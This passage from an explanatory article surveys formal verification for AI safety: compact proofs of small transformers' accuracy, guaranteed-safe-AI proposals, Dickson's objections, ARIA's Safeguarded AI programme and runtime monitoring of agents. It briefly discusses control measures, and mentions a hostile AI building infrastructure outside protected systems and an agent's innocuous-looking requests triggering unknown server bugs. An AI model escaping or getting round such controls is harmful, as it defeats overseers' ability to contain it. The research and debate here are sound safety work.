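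On [12, 30, 29, 5], about 77% of the attention goes to 30, 23% to 29 and almost none to the rest, so the answer is 30. On [30, 29, 29, 29], the three copies of 29 together get about 47%, so the margin is much smaller. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

Each proof combines a program and a theorem. The program C reads a network's weights and computes a number. The theorem is that for every network M of this design,

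```
C(M) ≤ accuracy of M
```

One theorem covers all 151 networks. The proof for each network is mostly a record of running C on its weights, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of operations C performs.

One version of C checks only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The last number matters because the network produces its answer at that position. For [12, 30, 29, 5], the program checks simpler lists such as [12, 30, 12, 5] and [29, 30, 29, 5]. Attention produces a weighted average, so if no wrong answer scores highest on any of the simpler lists, none can score highest on the original. If the network fails on a simpler list, the proof counts the original as wrong, even if the network gets it right. This proves an accuracy of at least 95.3% with about four million times fewer operations than brute force.

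Shorter proofs avoid going through every combination of three numbers. They group together all the numbers that are well below the largest and assume the worst for the whole group:

| What the proof does | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Checks lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Groups small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
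| Groups them and also simplifies some matrices | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Groups them, but adds worst cases naively | 2 million | 34.9% |

The gap between 70.2% and 34.9% comes from one trick for adding worst cases. Suppose the program needs the smallest value of f + g, where

```
f = 10y        g = z − 10y        y is 0 or 1,  z is 0 or 0.1
```

The sum of f and g is z, so it is never below 0. If the program minimizes f and g separately, it gets 0 (at y = 0) and −10 (at y = 1), which add up to a bound of −10. This is far too low because it uses two different values of y. The trick relies on z having little effect. The program replaces z in g with its average, 0.05, and adds this simplified g to f before minimizing, which gives 0.05. The part it left out is at least −0.05, so the bound is exactly 0. In the real proofs, f depends on a third variable, and checking all three together would take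 too long.

Some shortcuts fail completely. One gave a lower bound on accuracy of only 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, while random guessing would get about 1.6% right.

A major cause of such failures is noise in the weights. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Each matrix is close to a simple pattern, "the larger the number, the more attention", plus small errors with no visible structure. These errors barely matter once the matrices are multiplied, because the main pattern is then about 620 times as strong as the next. But multiplying the matrices out makes the proof longer. When the researchers instead bounded each matrix's errors separately and assumed that they combined in the worst possible way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

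More layers would probably make this worse. If the worst-case bound on an error grows by a factor of 1.5 at every layer, it grows by a factor of more than 600 million over 50 layers, even if most of the errors cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel. They suggest estimating the typical case instead, but such an estimate would not be a proof.

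Running time alone doesn't rule these methods out for language models. With a vocabulary of v tokens and k positions, the running time of the 95.3% proof grows roughly as v³k², and the main part of the 70.2% proof's running time grows roughly as v²k². For 50,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, that is about 10^20 and 10^15 steps, which computers can manage, unlike 10^4699. But both proofs depend on the network having a single layer and an algorithm that people understand. Language models have many layers, and nobody understands them in nearly enough detail.

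### Work since 2024

Later research has applied compact proofs to new tasks but not to large models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes follow-ups on transformers that learned modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, and more general operations from group theory. The follow-ups produced useful bounds, and more detailed explanations of a network gave better ones. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of networks, since a vague or wrong explanation leads to a loose bound or a long proof. Grading explanations is valuable for interpretability research but is a more modest goal than guaranteeing safety.

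Proofs might reach larger models with the help of a sparse crosscoder, an extra network that describes a model's internal activity with a small number of active "features" shared across its layers. A proof could then reason about features instead of individual weights. According to the 2026 paper, nobody has built such a proof yet.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about attention that hold for every change to an input up to a certain size, for example that the same few tokens keep getting the most attention. Its bounds preserve the constraint that attention weights sum to 1, which simple intervals would lose. The method still propagates bounds around one input at a time, so it can't establish how a model behaves on all prompts.

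The largest network in the 2026 verification competition, VGG-16, has 138 million weights, but the proofs about it cover only small changes to particular photographs. Proofs about performance over a whole distribution of inputs seem to exist only for toy transformers.

Lean can at least express theorems about larger models. George and colleagues define attention exactly in TorchLean, including the mask that stops a model from using later tokens. They also prove that the mathematical description of FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, gives the same result.

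### Guarantees without understanding the weights

Other researchers hope to make very capable AI safe without understanding its weights. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that this is the only path that guarantees control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts at essentially any task. In their view, an AI's computations are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions, and people can build precise formal models of physical, digital and social systems. People would then define guardrails and require the AI to prove that each action it recommends stays within them. The AI could remain inscrutable because a simple checker would examine its proofs. This approach requires the AI to show that an action is safe, which the braking shield determined itself.

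*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general framework with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier must produce a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification in the world model. For the braking car, the world model is the equations for the gap and the speed, the specification is that the car never hits the obstacle, and the verifier is a proof checker.

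The world model must include all future effects that matter to the specification, but it doesn't have to describe everything. A few equations may be enough for the car, but for a chatbot that must not mislead anyone, the model would have to include the people who read the chatbot's answers.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, argues that both proposals promise far too much, because proofs apply to symbols, not the physical world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would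 lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

He considers harmful DNA even harder. He argues that researchers would have to simulate a human body for years to predict exactly what a new virus would do to a person. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers also lack the data they would need to start such a simulation. Google scientists' map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

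A reply to Dickson rightly objects that nobody had proposed simulating whole bodies. The actual proposals include narrower goals, such as DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A program that refuses every sequence on a list can be specified about as clearly as the array program. But the proof would show only that the program follows the list, so it would still accept a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed.

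In the discussion under *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro agrees with most of Dickson's specific points but draws a different conclusion. He acknowledges that nobody can verify arbitrary software, but says engineers can design systems so that proofs are possible. He focuses on infrastructure, such as software without security holes and hardware that limits how much computing power an AI can use. He expected AI to make such proofs easy to produce, citing experts who thought it would reach PhD level at theorem proving by 2026. Recent results on verified code support that expectation.

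Another commenter accepts that people could prove a program secure against attack, but doubts that they could prove it harmless to everything else. A program might send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every such server, including its bugs. This is the strongest objection in the discussion for large models, because people want to use them for open-ended work that affects many other systems. Another participant points out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure outside the protected one.

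In the same discussion, Omohundro says formal models of machines can rest on the known laws of physics because he thinks those laws completely describe everyday phenomena. Others reply that engineers can't derive even the details of how water freezes from those laws without measurements to guide them. Both sides may be right, but the dispute matters less than it seems, because no advance in fundamental physics would have corrected the wrong value for the brakes that made the braking shield fail on a wet road.

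Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not with models, specifications or measurements. He predicted that AI would give major help against serious AI threats only once it reached superintelligence, if at all. That now looks too pessimistic for software security, where Claude's failed proofs have already exposed hundreds of bugs. His distinction between proving and modelling has held up better. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on language-model agents, reports that automatic translations of requirements into formal language usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning.

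Dickson also points out that someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the model answering is the one the proof is about. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Ammann (2026) treats this as an open problem and mentions zero-knowledge proofs as one line of work that could help. These proofs show that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it.

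### ARIA's change of course

The British research agency ARIA funds that programme, also called Safeguarded AI, with a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple, the guaranteed-safe-AI paper's first author, originally directed it, and Ammann directs it now. The 2024 plan was to demonstrate AI in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

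General AI models then improved faster than the agency had expected. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialized AI and moved its £18 million to open-source tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he would probably have selected none of the applicants, because he expected general models to learn the necessary skills anyway. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

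ARIA's programme is starting with cybersecurity. One idea is a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once used dedicated wires now run over the internet. An earlier US defence programme provides some precedent. Its verified components, such as seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed funding for cybersecurity work as open. ARIA's programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

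Ammann still wants the tools to handle learned certificates, such as Lyapunov functions for a power grid controlled by a neural network. But the project closest to large models concerns the software that runs them. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, an ARIA project with researchers at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, which aims to build this software with machine-checked guarantees. Several customers' queries may share a GPU, and a failure to keep them apart could be serious. A proof of this separation could hold for any weights, so it wouldn't restrict what the model writes.

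### What cheap proof search changes

Automating proof search mainly saves labour. Compact proofs could benefit, because vericoding suits the program C as well as it suits a certificate checker. C's specification is that the number it returns never exceeds the network's accuracy. An AI could try thousands of tricks like the one for adding worst cases, and a proof checker would reject any that were invalid. The AI could also help work out what a network's weights do, although a proof checker can't provide that understanding.

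Some true properties of ReLU networks may have no short proof for a search to find. In the worst case, proving a property of a ReLU network is as hard as proving that a logic puzzle has no solution, and most complexity theorists doubt that every unsolvable puzzle has a short proof that it is unsolvable. Trained networks may be easier than the worst case, as the aircraft networks were, but the noise in the four-number networks is a reason to doubt this.

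Without a short proof, even much faster computers couldn't check every prompt. A machine that had checked a billion billion prompts per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of the 10^4699 possible prompts.

If the property is false, a search that takes little compute may find a counterexample sooner, but it doesn't make a language model easier to repair than other networks.

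Easier proof search doesn't help when nobody can write the specification. Ammann expects that as proofs scale up, trust will increasingly rest on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. If AI also writes the specifications, people will have far more of them to read.

The best prospects for proof are therefore in the code that limits what a model can do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that securing even just the parts that can be defined formally would leave an AI agent far fewer weaknesses to exploit. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, monitoring agents while they run is the only approach in its field that companies have demonstrably put into production, and the guarantees from monitoring cover one or a few steps.

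The survey also describes an experiment with agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most of the unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. Suppose an agent withdraws money from one account and a monitor then blocks an unsafe deposit into another. The customer's money is now in neither account. Preventing this requires a specification for the whole transfer, including what should happen if it fails halfway.
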